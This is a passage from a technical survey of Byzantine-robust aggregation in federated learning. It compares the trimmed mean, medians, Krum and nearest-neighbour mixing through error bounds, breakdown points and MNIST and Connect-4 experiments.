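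In exchange, the median needs weaker assumptions about extreme values. Its proof requires gradients with bounded variance and skewness, while the trimmed mean's proof requires sub-exponential gradients. The median's proof also requires many more clients than the model has parameters, so the theorem doesn't apply to most neural networks.

### Rare large values

How fast the error grows with the fraction of attackers, $\alpha$, depends on how often honest data contain extreme values. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) assume only that the gradient has bounded variance in every direction. They consider stronger conditions, such as sub-exponential gradients, hard to verify and unlikely to hold in practice. Under their assumption, the unavoidable attack term is of order $\sqrt{\alpha/s}$ instead of $\alpha/\sqrt{s}$. Ignoring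 constants, that makes it about three times as large at 10% attackers and ten times as large at 1%.

The proof uses data that are almost always zero. Suppose one data point in 950 equals 31 and the rest equal 0, which gives a mean of about 0.033 and a standard deviation of about 1. If each client has 100 points, about 10% of clients hold at least one 31, and the others report exactly 0. Suppose instead that all honest data are 0 and that 10% of clients are attackers who imitate clients holding a 31. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it cannot determine whether the mean is 0.033 or 0.

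The example also shows that tolerance can increase error even when no clients are malicious. A server that trims 20% from each end would almost always remove every client with a 31 and return 0. Its error would be 0.033, about three times the sampling error of a plain average over 100 such clients. The theorem of Yin and colleagues still holds for these data, but it leaves out a constant that measures how heavy the tails are, and here that constant is several times the standard deviation.

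Similar data across clients do not guarantee that trimming adds little error. Even heavy trimming adds little error when honest gradients are roughly symmetric and nobody attacks, but if a few rare examples account for much of the average, trimming can remove them.

### Models with many parameters

The rates so far leave out the number of parameters, $d$. The trimmed mean trims each coordinate separately, so attackers can shift every coordinate at once by an amount that looks harmless in each. Shifting $d$ coordinates by $\delta$ moves the whole vector by $\delta\sqrt{d}$, which for a million parameters is $1000\delta$.

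Under bounded variance, Zhu and colleagues compare the rate for the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median with the lower bound:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha d}{s} + \frac{d^2}{ns}} \qquad\text{against}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{s} + \frac{d}{ns}}.$$

The coordinate-wise rules have an error that is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$. Attackers can also cause an error that grows with $\sqrt{d}$ under the geometric median, even though it does not treat coordinates separately.

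The crossover in the lower bound also depends on the dimension $d$. For normal data, the lower bound of Yin and colleagues is of order $\alpha/\sqrt{s} + \sqrt{d/(ns)}$. The two terms are equal at $\alpha = \sqrt{d/n}$, which is above one half whenever the number of parameters is more than a quarter of the number of clients. In a large model, sampling error could in principle be much larger than the error caused by attackers. In the trimmed mean's bound, $d$ multiplies both terms, so the crossover stays at $1/\sqrt{n}$.

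Filtering is one way to avoid the extra factor in the attack term. The server finds the direction in which the messages vary most, reduces the weight of those furthest out in that direction, and repeats until the remaining variation is small. This can expose an attack that shifts each coordinate only slightly, because the small shifts can add up to a large one along some direction.

The difficulty has been computing time, which grows much faster than the number of parameters in the versions that Zhu and colleagues analyse. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) gives a randomized version, RandEigen, whose running time is nearly proportional to the size of the messages. Its bound on the attackers' influence does not grow with $d$. In the paper's experiments, RandEigen lowered accuracy by at most 2% when there was no attack. The theory covers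 cases where fewer than one twelfth of the clients are attackers, but RandEigen also worked in tests with 20%.

### The 2018 experiments

Yin and colleagues tested both rules on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They divided the 60,000 training images at random among the clients, so honest clients held similar data. The Byzantine clients computed their gradients correctly but from false labels, replacing each digit $y$ with $9 - y$. Test accuracy was as follows:

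| Model | Clients | Byzantine | Plain average, no attack | Plain average, attacked | Median, attacked | Trimmed mean, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 40 | 5% | 88.0% | 76.8% | 87.2% | 86.9% |
| Convolutional network | 10 | 10% | 94.3% | 77.3% | 87.4% | 90.7% |

Both rules recovered most of the accuracy that the attack destroyed. Compared with averaging without an attack, the trimmed mean lost 1.1 points with logistic regression and 3.6 with the convolutional network, a neural network for images. The median lost 0.8 points with logistic regression and 6.9 with the convolutional network.

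The 0.3-point gap between the two rules in logistic regression is about the size of the sampling noise on 10,000 test images, but the 3.3-point gap in the other test is larger than that noise. One likely reason for the larger gap is that the median of ten values averages only the middle two, while the trimmed mean averages eight. Clients in that test also computed each gradient from a tenth of their data, which made their messages noisier, so averaging fewer values increased the error more.

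We can learn little from these figures about how error grows with $\beta$, because Yin and colleagues set $\beta = \alpha$ in both tests and did not vary it. They also did not report results for either robust rule without an attack. The losses therefore combine the effects of trimming, the attack, and the absence of the honest data that the malicious clients would otherwise have contributed. False labels are also a mild attack compared with what a Byzantine client could send.

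### Sparse softmax regression in 2026

The dependence on $\beta$ has changed little in recent work, although newer results handle many parameters better. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression*, study models that assign each example to one of $K$ classes using $d$ features, of which at most $k$ matter for any class. One central machine holds data of its own. It corrects its own gradient with the trimmed mean of all the machines' gradients, and it penalizes large coefficients so that most of them become zero. The distance to the true coefficients is at most of order

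$$K^{5/2}\sqrt{k \log(Kd)}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{ns}} + \frac{2\beta + \alpha}{1 - 2\beta}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{s}}\right).$$

The error depends on the number of features only through a logarithm, so thousands of irrelevant features add little to it. In the brackets, $2\beta$ stands for honest values that the server trims, $\alpha$ for attackers' values that survive, and $1-2\beta$ for the share of values the server keeps. *Byzantine-Robust Sparse Regression with Missing Covariates* (2026) also separates honest sampling error from the error due to trimming and false reports. It adds a third part, which depends on how far the central machine's data differ from the honest average and on how wrong the current estimate is.

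With 10% attackers, the factor in front of $1/\sqrt{s}$ rises from 0.375 at $\beta = 10\%$ to 4.5 at $\beta = 40\%$. Even with no attackers, it rises from 0.25 to 4, so the guarantee weakens sixteenfold. Wang and colleagues note that their method reaches the best possible rate when $\alpha = 0$, but that result requires $\beta$ to be at most a fixed multiple of $\alpha$, so it applies at $\alpha = 0$ only if nothing is trimmed.

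Yin and colleagues found the crossover at the same point. If $\alpha$ is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ and $\beta$ is a fixed multiple of $\alpha$, the error is of the same order as if one machine had fitted the model to all the data.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that spreading the same data over more clients can make robustness harder. Suppose there are 10,000 data points and 10% of clients are attackers. Ignoring constants, the sampling term is 0.01 however the data are divided. The attack term $\alpha/\sqrt{s}$ is 0.003 with 10 clients, 0.01 with 100 and 0.032 with 1,000, because each honest client's gradient becomes noisier, which lets attackers add more error. The theorem covers only systems in which each client has far more data points than there are clients, and the amount of data each client needs rises steeply with the number of classes.

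They also tested the method on 67,557 positions from the board game Connect-4, each with one of three outcomes. With ten clients, two of them Byzantine, the plain average reached 26.8% accuracy, while the trimmed mean and the median both reached 75.1%. A model fitted to the pooled data reached 74.5%, so the two robust rules showed no visible loss in accuracy. But without an attack-free run of the plain average, we cannot tell how much error trimming itself adds. Accuracy fell moderately when the share of attackers rose to 30%, and also when the same data were spread over 20 clients instead of 10, as the theory predicts.

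## Can a better aggregation rule avoid the cost?

Every aggregation rule that tolerates $\hat f$ attackers has a worst-case error that grows with $\hat f$, and the trimmed mean already has the smallest one possible. Other rules can still be more accurate on many inputs. The trimmed mean discards the extremes of every coordinate even when no one is attacking, and a rule that better distinguishes honest outliers from attackers might avoid some of that loss in accuracy.

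### A limit on every rule

The robustness coefficient $\kappa$ from Allouah and colleagues can also measure how a rule set for $\hat f$ attackers performs when only $f \le \hat f$ are present. A rule is $(f, \kappa)$-robust if its squared aggregation error is at most $\kappa$ times the variance among the honest messages, whichever $n - f$ of the messages are honest. A rule tolerates $\hat f$ attackers if it is $(\hat f, \kappa)$-robust for some finite $\kappa$. Chen and colleagues prove that the same $\kappa$ then works for every smaller $f$. This holds because the average of $n - f$ messages equals the average of the means of all their subsets of size $n - \hat f$. The rule's output is close to each of those means, so it is also close to their average.

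The guarantee therefore never gets weaker when there are fewer attackers. But a small example shows that it can't ensure the error vanishes, even when nobody attacks.

Suppose $n - \hat f$ clients send 0 and $\hat f$ clients send 1. The clients that send 1 could all be Byzantine. The honest messages would then all be 0, with zero variance, so a rule that tolerates $\hat f$ attackers must return exactly 0.

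Now let the ones all be honest, with $f$ Byzantine clients among those who sent 0. The server receives the same messages as before and again returns 0. This time the honest average is $p = \hat f/(n-f)$ and the honest variance is $p(1-p)$, so the ratio of squared error to variance is

$$\frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\hat f}{n - f - \hat f}.$$

For any rule that tolerates $\hat f$ attackers, however it works, the coefficient $\kappa$ against $f$ attackers can't be lower than this. Choosing the output at random doesn't help, because a rule with no error in the first case must return 0 every time.

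Allouah and colleagues had this bound for $f = \hat f$, where it equals $\hat f/(n - 2\hat f)$. Yang and colleagues proved the case with no attackers, where it equals $\hat f/(n - \hat f)$, and Chen and colleagues extended it to every $f$ from 0 to $\hat f$. (A remark in the paper by Chen and colleagues misprints the no-attacker bound as $\hat f/(n - 2\hat f)$. Their table of coefficients has it right.)

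For 16 clients, the lower bound on $\kappa$ is as follows:

| Tolerance $\hat f$ | No attackers, $f = 0$ | Four attackers, $f = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | no guarantee |
| 2 | 0.14 | no guarantee |
| 3 | 0.23 | no guarantee |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.78 | 1.40 |

These are squared errors relative to the honest variance. Without attackers, their square roots equal the error of $\sqrt{\beta/(1-\beta)}$ standard deviations found earlier for the trimmed mean, so no other rule has a smaller worst case.

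At $\hat f = 4$, the bound is 0.33 without attackers and 0.50 with four, so two thirds of it comes from the tolerance alone. Attackers matter much more when the tolerance is near its upper limit. Without them, the bound stays below 1 because $\hat f < n/2$, but with $f = \hat f$ it grows without limit. It is 3.5 for 7 attackers among 16 clients and 49 for 49 attackers among 99.

At low tolerance the bound on squared error is roughly $\beta = \hat f/n$, so the error grows like $\sqrt\beta$. Tolerating one client in a hundred permits an error of 0.1 standard deviations. At these low levels, the error grows faster than the rate proportional to $\beta$ that Yin and colleagues proved for the trimmed mean, because they assumed that extreme honest values are rare, while the bound here requires no assumptions about the honest messages.

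### From one round to a whole training run

Later rounds do not necessarily correct an error made in an earlier round. Chen and colleagues show this with an example that repeats the zeros and ones in every round.

In one example, 16 honest clients train a model with one parameter $w$. Twelve clients have the loss $w^2$ and four have the loss $(w+1)^2$. The average loss is lowest at $w = -\tfrac14$, where it is 0.1875. In every round, the twelve clients send identical updates that pull the model towards 0. A rule that tolerates four attackers must return exactly that update, because the other four clients might be Byzantine. Training therefore settles at $w = 0$, where the average loss is 0.25, a third above the minimum.

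That third is the 0.33 in the table, and the two values match exactly in general. In this family of examples, the final loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by a fraction $\hat f/(n - f - \hat f)$, so a tolerance of 7 would leave the final loss 78% above the lowest possible loss.

For general honest losses, the theorem uses the heterogeneity $G^2$. For any rule that tolerates $\hat f$ attackers, and any starting point and constant step size, there are losses for which the average squared gradient over a long run is at least

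$$\frac{\hat f\, G^2}{n - f - \hat f},$$

unless the model never moves at all. The gap between the final loss and the lowest possible loss is at least this quantity divided by $2\mu$, where $\mu$ is the constant in the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality. This inequality makes optimization easy in the absence of attackers, so the error does not come from training getting stuck. Yang and colleagues proved tight lower bounds of this kind for the case with no attackers and one gradient step per round. Chen and colleagues cover federated averaging, where each client takes many steps before it uploads.

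Training error also has proven upper bounds. With suitable step sizes and a rule of coefficient $\kappa$, the average squared gradient is at most $90\kappa G^2$, and the loss gap is at most $45\kappa G^2/\mu$. If $\kappa$ is within a constant factor of its lower bound, both upper bounds have the same order as the lower bounds on training error. The order $\hat f G^2/(n - f - \hat f)$ is therefore correct, although with a factor of 90, the actual error could be far below the upper bound.

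Allouah and colleagues cite a limit that applies to every learning algorithm, including those that track each client's behaviour over time instead of applying a robust rule in each round. If an algorithm guarantees a squared gradient of at most $\varepsilon$ against $f$ attackers for all smooth losses with heterogeneity $G^2$, then $\varepsilon$ must be at least of order $(f/n)\,G^2$.

### Why the tolerance can't simply be lower

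The table omits tolerances below the actual number of attackers, because some of the attackers' values then survive trimming and can shift the result without limit. The damage can also keep growing over a training run, even if the honest clients agree completely. Chen and colleagues give every honest client the same loss, $w^2/2$, which ordinary gradient descent minimizes easily. In round $t$ each attacker uploads a value equal to $n$ times the size of the honest clients' value, plus $t$. With 16 clients, four attackers and a tolerance of three, one attacker's value survives among the ten that the server averages. The parameter is at least $t/10$ after that round, so it grows for as long as training continues, from any starting point and with any constant step size.

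The theorem shows only that some rules with tolerance $\hat f$ diverge when $f > \hat f$. A median can't diverge in this way with four attackers among 16 clients, because it tolerates seven. But that protection adds prediction error in every round, whether or not there are attackers.

### How close known rules come to the limit

Chen and colleagues show that one particular combination of rules comes within a constant factor of the bound for every $f \le \hat f$. It starts with nearest-neighbour mixing, a method from Allouah and colleagues that prepares the messages for another rule:

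1. For each message $x_i$, the server finds the $n - \hat f$ messages nearest to it, counting $x_i$ itself.
2. It replaces $x_i$ with the average of those messages.
3. It applies a robust rule, such as Krum, to the $n$ averages.

Krum on its own has a weakness at low tolerance. It returns a single client's message, and one honest message can be a whole standard deviation from the honest average even if there is hardly anything to defend against. After mixing, each message is itself an average over most of the clients. Any two of these averages share at least $n - 2\hat f$ of their ingredients, so they lie much closer together than the original messages did, and picking one of them does less harm. Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing turns a coefficient $\kappa$ into at most $8\hat f(\kappa + 1)/(n - \hat f)$ when $f = \hat f$. For Krum the result is at most $56\hat f/(n - 2\hat f)$. The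 analysis by Chen and colleagues for any $f \le \hat f$ has slightly larger constants and gives

$$\kappa \le \frac{84\,\hat f}{n - f - \hat f}.$$

In the example of twelve zeros and four ones, with $\hat f = 4$, the twelve messages nearest to any 0 are the zeros, so mixing leaves them at 0. The twelve nearest to any 1 are the four ones and eight zeros, so the ones become $\tfrac13$. Mixing reduces the variance ninefold, but it also moves the average of the messages from 0.25 to 0.083. Krum then picks 0, so the error is necessarily the same as for any other rule that tolerates four attackers.

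This table compares the coefficients that Allouah and colleagues proved for $f = \hat f$, with numbers for 16 clients:

| Rule | Upper bound on $\kappa$ | $\hat f = 1$ | $\hat f = 4$ | $\hat f = 7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | $4\left(\frac{n-\hat f}{n-2\hat f}\right)^2$ | 4.6 | 9 | 81 |
| Coordinate-wise median | $4\left(\frac{n-\hat f}{n-2\hat f}\right)^2$ | 4.6 | 9 | 81 |
| Krum | $\frac{6(n-\hat f)}{n-2\hat f}$ | 6.4 | 9 | 27 |
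| Trimmed mean | $\frac{6\hat f(n-\hat f)}{(n-2\hat f)^2}$ | 0.46 | 4.5 | 94.5 |
| Mixing, then Krum | $\frac{56\hat f}{n-2\hat f}$ | 4 | 28 | 196 |
| Lower bound for any rule | $\frac{\hat f}{n-2\hat f}$ | 0.07 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Of the rules compared here, only mixing followed by Krum has a proven coefficient that stays within a fixed multiple of the lower bound at every tolerance. But that multiple is so large that the trimmed mean has the better guarantee in all three columns. Mixing followed by Krum would have the better guarantee only at a tolerance above about 47% of the clients.

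Upper bounds are a poor basis for ranking rules, though, since a large one may just come from a loose proof. Bareilles and colleagues criticize $(f, \kappa)$-robustness for this reason, since a rule that satisfies the definition with $\kappa = 5$ also satisfies it with $\kappa = 50$. Their own definition allows only the smallest valid value, and it shows that some coefficients earlier work considered tight are loose. They improve Krum's constant from 6 to about 5.83 and prove that its true coefficient is at least $(n-2)/(n - 2\hat f + 2)$ for even $n$. With 16 clients and $\hat f = 1$, this bound is 0.88, twelve times the lower bound for any rule, so Krum's weakness at low tolerance is not just the result of a loose proof.

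Bareilles and colleagues leave open the exact coefficients of the trimmed mean and the two medians, but a short argument is enough to determine the trimmed mean's coefficient.

### The trimmed mean meets the limit exactly

In any one coordinate, at most $f$ of the values that the server receives come from attackers, so the $i$-th lowest value overall is at least the $(i-f)$-th lowest honest value. The server averages the $(\hat f + 1)$-th to $(n - \hat f)$-th lowest values, so its result is at least the average of the $(\hat f - f + 1)$-th to $(n - f - \hat f)$-th lowest honest values. Including the honest values below those can only lower the average, so the result is also at least the average of the lowest $n - f - \hat f$ honest values. By the same reasoning from the other end, it is at most the average of the highest $n - f - \hat f$ honest values.

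Both of these averages leave out $\hat f$ of the $n - f$ honest values. Leaving out $\hat f$ values can move an average by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat f}{n - f - \hat f}}$$

standard deviations. The shift is largest when the omitted values all equal one number and the rest all equal another, as with the zeros and ones. Squaring this and adding up the coordinates gives $\kappa \le \hat f/(n - f - \hat f)$, which is the lower bound for any rule.

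With 16 clients and $f = \hat f = 4$, the trimmed mean's exact coefficient is 0.5, while the published bound was 4.5. The exact formula agrees with the value Yang and colleagues found for the trimmed mean without attackers, $\hat f/(n - \hat f)$. It also explains the error in the earlier example with eleven clients, where seven honest clients reported 0, three reported 10 and one client was an attacker. At $\hat f = 3$ the coefficient is 3/7, which limits the error to $\sqrt{3/7}$ standard deviations, or exactly 3, the same error the attacker caused.

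The coordinate-wise median is the trimmed mean with the largest possible $\hat f$. With 16 clients, its coefficient is therefore $7/(9 - f)$, or 0.78 without attackers and 1.4 with four. Since it always tolerates seven attackers, its coefficients are those in the bottom row of the first table, even if the operator only needs protection from one. The geometric median also tolerates seven, so its coefficient can't be lower than those figures.

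MultiKrum does worse than the trimmed mean by this measure. Bareilles and colleagues examine the version that averages the $n - \hat f$ lowest-scoring messages, and prove that when $n > 3\hat f$ its coefficient is at least $4\hat f/(n - 2\hat f)$, which is four times the trimmed mean's. Their example with 16 clients and $\hat f = 4$ has four honest clients at −1, eight honest clients at 0 and four attackers just below 1. The attackers are slightly closer to the centre than the honest clients at −1, so MultiKrum keeps the attackers and drops those honest clients. It returns about $\tfrac13$, while the honest average is $-\tfrac13$. The trimmed mean removes both the attackers and the clients at −1 and returns 0, which halves the error and so cuts the squared error to a quarter.

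### Better rules on other inputs

A coefficient describes how a rule performs on its worst set of messages. Two rules with equally bad worst cases can perform very differently on other messages, so the coefficient alone doesn't show that the trimmed mean is the best rule to use.

*Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) uses inputs much like the earlier example in which trimming removed every client's only nonzero value. With 16 clients and a tolerance of one, the fifteen honest clients each send a 1 in a different coordinate and 0 everywhere else, and the attacker sends all zeros. The trimmed mean again returns the zero vector. The honest average has $\tfrac{1}{15}$ in each of the fifteen coordinates, so the error is the length of that average, 0.26.

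Any rule whose output must stay within the range of the honest clients' values in every coordinate has the same problem here. Only one client has a nonzero value in a given coordinate, and the server can't rule out that this client is the attacker. If it is, the honest values in that coordinate are all 0, so 0 is the only output guaranteed to stay within the range.

A rule that compares whole messages can do better than the trimmed mean. Minimum-diameter averaging finds the set of $n - \hat f$ messages with the smallest distance between its two furthest members, then averages that set. On this input it averages 15 of the 16 messages. At worst it leaves out one honest client and includes the attacker, which causes an error of 0.067. Its squared error is at most a fifteenth of the trimmed mean's.

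The method can be slow because it may have to compare every possible group of $n - \hat f$ clients. For 100 clients and a tolerance of 10, there are about 17 trillion such groups. Nearest-neighbour mixing needs only the distances between pairs of clients. If the server mixes the messages in this example before applying the trimmed mean, each of the 16 messages becomes an average of 14 honest messages and the attacker's zeros. Trimming these averages does little harm, and the final error is again at most 0.067.

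Mixing cannot improve the trimmed mean's worst-case coefficient, which is already as low as possible. Yet it made a very large difference when Allouah and colleagues tested it on MNIST. They used 17 clients, four of them Byzantine, with honest clients holding very different mixes of digits, and ran five kinds of attack. For each rule, this table gives the accuracy under whichever attack hurt it most:

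| Rule | Without mixing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 79.0% |

Averaging reached 98.0% without attackers. The trimmed mean did worst against sign flipping, a simple attack in which Byzantine clients reverse the direction of their updates.

Allouah and colleagues noticed the mismatch with theory, in which the trimmed mean already has a coefficient of the best possible order unless the fraction of attackers is close to one half. They suggest that an average-case analysis might explain why mixing still helps so much. One likely reason, suggested by the example with fifteen coordinates, is that clients in a model with many parameters can each be unusual in different coordinates, and mixing preserves more of what they send. These accuracies were all measured with attackers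 present, so they do not show how much mixing would recover when the tolerance is high and nobody attacks.

### What would have to give

The lower bound requires only that the rule return a message whenever $n - \hat f$ clients send exactly that message. To avoid the bound, a designer would have to drop this requirement.

Cambus and colleagues study this requirement among several others, which distributed computing calls validity conditions. They also measure error differently. The server considers every group of $n - \hat f$ clients, computes each group's average, and finds the smallest ball that contains all of these averages. The measure is the distance from the rule's output to the honest average, divided by the ball's radius. A rule then gets no blame for a large error on inputs where the candidates for the honest average are far apart. For fewer than a third Byzantine clients and $d$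 parameters, the best achievable ratios are:

| Condition | What the rule must do | Best worst-case ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Weak validity | Return $v$ if all clients are honest and send $v$ | 1 |
| Strong validity | Return $v$ if all honest clients send $v$ | 2 |
| Box validity | Stay within the honest range in every coordinate | between $\sqrt{\tfrac12\min\{\lfloor (n-\hat f)/\hat f\rfloor,\, d\}}$ and $2\sqrt{\min\{n, d\}}$ |
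| Convex validity | Return a weighted average of honest messages | $2d$, and only if $n > (d+1)\hat f$ |

A stricter validity condition may force the output further from the honest clients' average. Convex validity is impractical for any large model because, with a million parameters, tolerating even one attacker would require more than a million clients.

The lower bound $\hat f/(n - f - \hat f)$ assumes only strong validity. Of the conditions in the table, only weak validity would allow a rule to escape it. The rule with the ratio of 1 is an example, and it returns the centre of the ball. With twelve zeros and four ones, the averages of twelve clients range from 0 to $\tfrac13$, so it returns $\tfrac16$. If all the clients are honest, the true average is $\tfrac14$ and the error is $\tfrac1{12}$, which is a third of the minimum error for any rule with strong validity on this input.

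If the four clients are attackers who send 1000 instead of 1, the averages range from 0 to 333 and the rule returns 167, although all twelve honest clients sent 0. By sending larger values, the attackers can move the result as far as they like, so the rule gains its accuracy on honest data by giving up all protection against them.

The server could compromise by giving the four clients some weight when they send 1 and none when they send 1000, but it would have to know which of the two is plausible. It can't learn this from the messages alone, because without information about scale it has no reason to treat a gap of 1 differently from a gap of 1000. If the server knew in advance roughly how far honest clients differ, it could accept a small, limited error when most clients agree and do better when an honest minority disagrees. The lower bound would no longer apply, because it covers only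 rules that have to work for any honest spread. Some rules do use such knowledge, but the server has to obtain it first.

The requirement also depends on what attackers can do. A server must ignore the ones because Byzantine clients can send any message. Clients that can only mislabel their data may be unable to send the ones, in which case ignoring them gives no protection. This fits the finding of *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* that robust rules are too conservative against such clients. Byzantine clients can also harm performance on new data more than clients that only poison their data. *Byzantine Failures Harm the Generalization of Robust Distributed Learning Algorithms* (2025) derives a lower bound of order $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$ on how sensitive training can be to a single data point when at least a third of the clients are Byzantine.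 The expression under the root equals the lower bound on $\kappa$ for $f = \hat f$.

### When the worst case is close to reality

Real gradients from $n - \hat f$ clients never agree exactly, but the argument still holds with some noise. Suppose the twelve clients near 0 differ from one another by a standard deviation of 0.1. The trimmed mean with $\hat f = 4$ has a coefficient of 0.5 against four attackers, so its result must lie within $\sqrt{0.5} \times 0.1 \approx 0.07$ of the twelve clients' average. If the other four are honest, the average of all sixteen is about 0.25, so the rule's result is too low by at least about 0.18. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the limit rises to 0.35, and the guarantee allows the rule to return 0.25.

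The bound is therefore most relevant when a minority of honest clients differs clearly from a majority that closely agrees. The error never averages out if the minority is the same in every round, as in the example with twelve clients at $w^2$ and four at $(w+1)^2$, where the server overrules the same four each time. If honest clients differ only by chance, a different few are extreme in each round, and the errors partly cancel over training.

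## How do differences among honest clients raise the cost?

Since the squared aggregation error can reach $\kappa$ times the variance among honest messages, a robust rule costs more the more honest clients differ.

Honest messages differ for three reasons. Clients hold different data. To save time, each client usually computes its gradient from a small random batch of its data. And some systems add random noise to the messages, so that nobody can work out what a client's data contain. If these sources are independent, their variances add up, and the expected squared aggregation error is at most about

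$$\kappa\,(G^2 + \sigma^2 + d\tau^2).$$

Here $G^2$ is the heterogeneity, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a client's batch gradient around its full gradient, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the privacy noise in each of the model's $d$ parameters.

| Source of spread | Do more rounds remove it? | Does more data per client remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Different data, $G^2$ | No | Only the part that is due to chance |
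| Small random batches, $\sigma^2$ | Yes, if clients average their gradients over rounds | Only if clients use it for larger batches |
| Privacy noise, $d\tau^2$ | No, since each extra round requires more noise | Not if the noise has to hide whole clients |

### Differences that grow with the gradient

The bound $G^2$ has to hold for every possible model, including very bad ones. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust Distributed Learning* that no finite $G^2$ does this even for least-squares regression. In their example, two clients fit a model that multiplies a single input by one parameter, $w$. Client 1 has a data point with input 1 and target 0, so its gradient is $w$. Client 2 has a data point with input 0, so $w$ doesn't affect its prediction and its gradient is always 0. The variance of the two gradients is $w^2/4$, which exceeds any fixed bound once $w$ is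 large enough.

They therefore use a weaker condition, which was already common in the theory of federated learning without attackers. Let $\mathcal{L}_i$ be the loss of client $i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ the average loss of the honest clients, who form the set $H$. The honest clients satisfy $(G, B)$-gradient dissimilarity if, for every $w$,

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \|\nabla \mathcal{L}_i(w) - \nabla \mathcal{L}(w)\|^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\,\|\nabla \mathcal{L}(w)\|^2.$$

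Setting $B = 0$ gives the old condition. In the example, the average gradient is $w/2$, so the condition holds with $G = 0$ and $B = 1$.

Roughly, $G$ measures how far apart the clients' own best models are, and $B$ measures how much the clients differ in how steeply their losses rise away from those models. In the earlier example with losses $w^2$ and $(w+1)^2$, the clients' losses have different minimizers but rise equally steeply around them, so $B = 0$.

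For smooth convex losses, Allouah and colleagues prove that the condition holds with $B^2 = 2L_{\max}/\mu - 1$, where $L_{\max}$ bounds the curvature of every client's loss and $\mu$ is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz constant of the average loss. For example, if $L_{\max}/\mu = 5$, the condition holds with $B = 3$ and may also hold with a smaller $B$.

### A lower breakdown point

When $B$ is above zero, no algorithm can withstand almost half the clients being malicious. Allouah and colleagues prove that a bounded error is possible only if

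$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2 + B^2}.$$

The breakdown point is one third for $B = 1$ and one sixth for $B = 2$. With 16 clients, the limit falls from seven attackers at $B = 0$ to five at $B = 1$ and two at $B = 2$.

A simplified version of the proof needs only three clients, one of them Byzantine. Client 1 has the loss $(w-100)^2/2$, client 3 has the loss $w^2/2$, and client 2 has only inputs of 0, so its gradient is always 0. If client 3 is the attacker, the best model for the honest clients is $w = 100$. If client 1 is the attacker, it is $w = 0$. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it cannot tell which client is the attacker. Client 2 is honest in both cases, but its data don't help because they contain no information about $w$. Replacing 100 with larger numbers increases the error without limit, while the honest clients still satisfy the condition with $G = 0$ and $B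 = 1$.

The same construction gives the general formula when there are $f$ clients on each side and $n - 2f$ uninformative ones in between. The variance among the honest gradients is $(n-2f)/f$ times the squared average gradient, so $B^2 = n/f - 2$ and $f/n = 1/(2+B^2)$.

So attackers only have to match the number of honest clients whose data bear on a given parameter. For a parameter that matters only for a rare disease, those clients may be a few hospitals out of many.

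In an experiment on MNIST, Allouah and colleagues gave each of ten honest clients images of a single digit and added between one and nine attackers, who reversed the direction of their updates. They tried Krum, the trimmed mean and both medians, each after nearest-neighbour mixing. All four failed as soon as attackers made up more than a quarter of the clients. A breakdown point of a quarter corresponds to $B^2 = 2$, but they estimated $B$ only with a heuristic, and another algorithm might have tolerated more attackers. The experiment is good evidence that the practical limit can be far below one half, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

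### An error that no algorithm can remove

Below the breakdown point, training can succeed, but some error remains. For strongly convex losses, Allouah and colleagues prove that an algorithm cannot guarantee a gap between the final honest loss and the lowest possible one smaller than

$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n - (2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2.$$

With 16 clients, the middle factor is as follows:

| Attackers $f$ | $B = 0$ | $B = 1$ | $B = 2$ |
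|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.43 | unbounded |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | unbounded |
| 5 | 0.83 | 5.00 | unbounded |

With a single attacker, $B$ hardly matters. With five, raising $B$ from 0 to 1 makes the unavoidable error six times as large.

Robust gradient descent comes close to this limit. If its rule has coefficient $\kappa$ and $\kappa B^2 < 1$, the average squared gradient over a long run is at most

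$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1 - \kappa B^2}$$

plus a term that fades with more rounds. Substituting the lowest possible coefficient, $\kappa = f/(n-2f)$, turns this into $fG^2/(n - (2+B^2)f)$, which has the same form as the lower bound. Allouah and colleagues knew of no rule with exactly that coefficient, so they could guarantee success only up to a somewhat lower fraction of attackers. The trimmed mean does have that coefficient, by the argument given earlier, so it works right up to the breakdown point.

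The condition $\kappa B^2 < 1$ also limits the tolerance when nobody attacks. The trimmed mean's coefficient is then $\hat f/(n - \hat f)$, and the condition becomes

$$\frac{\hat f}{n} < \frac{1}{1 + B^2}.$$

For $B = 2$, that allows a tolerance of three among 16 clients.

Suppose 16 honest clients train a model that starts at $w = 0$. Four have the loss $(w-100)^2/2$, and the other twelve have no information about $w$, so their gradients are always 0. This gives $B^2 = 3$ and a limit of one quarter, which a server with $\hat f = 4$ reaches. In every round, the server trims the four informative messages along with four zeros and averages the remaining eight zeros. This trimming keeps the model at 0 even though no client is malicious. A plain average would have taken it to 100.

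### Batch noise in the same formula

The bounds so far assume that clients compute exact gradients. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, extend them to random batches and find that two errors remain after any number of rounds, of order

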